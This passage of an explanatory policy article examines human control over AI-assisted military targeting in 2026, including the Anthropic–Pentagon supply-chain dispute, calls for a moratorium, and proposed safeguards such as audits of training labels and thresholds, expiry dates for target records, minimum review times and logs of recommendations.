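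The broadest statement about human decisions came on 20 November, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a CNBC interview that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) quotes China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

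No published text records an agreement on military decisions. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent's phrase would at least cover recommendations, since accepting one is a military decision that uses AI. But being "involved" is a low bar, because even the officer called B., who spent 20 seconds on each name, was involved in every decision he approved.

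### Limits set by suppliers

A company can restrict what a military does with its products, as Microsoft did when it disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions. The main American case is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that Anthropic sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

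The designation rests on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found the designation under one law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. The majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

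Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons didn't cover target recommendations. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces in Iran used Claude within the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. A system can do both while a person still makes the decision. Anthropic's condition on surveillance protected only Americans, so it wouldn't have kept Samir's phone records out of the software.

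Trump's June memorandum makes it harder for other suppliers to set limits. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or substantially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though the memorandum allows waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

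The government reasonably fears that a supplier could switch off software in the middle of a battle. A company could address this fear by giving up any technical means of interference while keeping a written limit on use, but the "any lawful use" clause rules out that compromise too.

Even if a supplier's limit holds, the customer can go to a competitor. JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* reports that more than 560 Google employees urged their company in April to refuse classified military work, but Google and OpenAI have both agreed to supply the Pentagon.

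### Calls for a halt

Some groups want to stop the software from proposing targets at all. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the campaign group Article 36, calls on states to halt AI-based target recommendations until international rules exist. It says those rules should prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse to have their personal data used in this way, and require states to be able to trace what the software did.

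In June 2026 more than 200 groups and advocates went further and called for an immediate halt to AI in kill chains. They argued that a human in the loop risks becoming a way of "rubber-stamping" killing. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI "as the basis for targeting decisions" until militaries can show, among other things, that they obtained the data lawfully and that the systems work at a speed and scale their users can follow.

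The differences in wording affect which software each rule would stop. Article 36's halt would stop both Samir's suspicion score and the yellow box that Maven draws around a tank, because each identifies something to attack. It wouldn't stop a program that only warned of old intelligence, as the Pentagon's platform reportedly did before the strike on the school in Minab. A ban on all AI in the kill chain could remove such a warning if the warning relied on AI. Human Rights Watch's wording leaves unclear what counts as the basis of a decision, so an army could keep the suspicion scores, add a 20-second check and say that the officer's judgement was the basis.

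### The case for permissive rules

Governments that oppose new restrictions expect AI to bring military advantages and protect people. In his memorandum, Trump wrote that AI can protect American troops and "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and that competitors use it with little regard for human oversight. At the November conference, the United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous technologies. Commanders such as Admiral Brad Cooper value the hours that software saves. A country would lose that time if it stopped using the software while its enemies continued.

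Article 36 replies that "imagined benefits for civilians in hypothetical scenarios" shouldn't outweigh the harm already seen in wars. That is partly fair, but the harm in Gaza and Iran also came from loose rules and unchecked files. The case for permissive rules is strongest where testers can check the software's answers, as with tanks or stale records, and much weaker for suspicion scores. Human Rights Watch objects to testing systems in combat, where failures harm real people.

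A halt would also be hard to verify. A platform like Maven handles supplies and readiness as well as targets. US Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped select the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and a government that can't determine this about its own strikes can't prove to others that it has stopped using AI to select them.

### Safeguards short of a halt

Armies could adopt narrower measures without waiting for a treaty. Each would work at a different point between the data and the strike.

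| Safeguard | Stage | Failure it would catch | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on reusing personal data | Collection | A permit application that feeds a suspicion score | Errors in data the force may use |
| Audit of training labels | Classification | Rescue workers recorded as fighters | Mistakes in files that the auditors also rely on |
| Audit of thresholds | Classification | Officers lowering the cut-off when names run short | An innocent man with a high score |
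| Expiry dates for target records | Classification and engagement | A warehouse that has become a clinic | A change of use soon after renewal |
| Minimum review | Engagement | A file that nobody has read | Samir's case, if the file holds only phone records |
| Log of every recommendation | All three | Repeated errors, once somebody studies the log | The first error of its kind |

Auditing labels means giving a random sample of training records to people who haven't seen the original labels and asking them who belongs in the category. At two hours each, 300 records would take ten analysts six ten-hour days. The auditors need a written definition of a fighter, or they will only repeat the first team's guess. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to do this work, since Turkey, for one, has formally stated that the UN text doesn't require anyone to share training data.

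A threshold needs a new audit whenever someone changes it. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold added 10,000 names, 30% of them wrong. Checking 100 of the new names at random would have turned up about 30 errors, enough to show that the old error rate of 10% no longer held. That check is little work when thousands of attacks might follow.

A minimum review time mainly limits how fast officers can make decisions. If 20 officers must each spend five minutes on a decision, they can make 240 an hour, not 1,000. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that has chosen a faster method can't use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions, and a fixed minimum would add a measurable standard to that argument. But an officer can leave a file open for five minutes without reading it. It would be harder to fake compliance with a rule requiring one piece of evidence from outside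 the data that produced the score. In Samir's case, looking for that evidence might have led an officer to the order book.

Expiry dates would have caught both the imaginary warehouse and, if the leaks are right, the real school. They need to do more than display a warning, since officials reportedly ignored several about Minab. An expired record could drop off the target list until somebody enters new, dated evidence of what the building is used for. Without that requirement, a hurried staff could renew 10,000 records with one click. Commanders would still need an exception for a launcher that is about to fire, if somebody can see what it is.

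A log of a thousand recommendations an hour, at 50 kilobytes each, would take up only 1.2 gigabytes a day. Deciding who may read it is harder, because the entries would reveal intelligence sources. If only the unit that approved the strikes has access, its officers can learn from their mistakes, but a family asking why a drone followed someone home will still depend on that unit for an answer.
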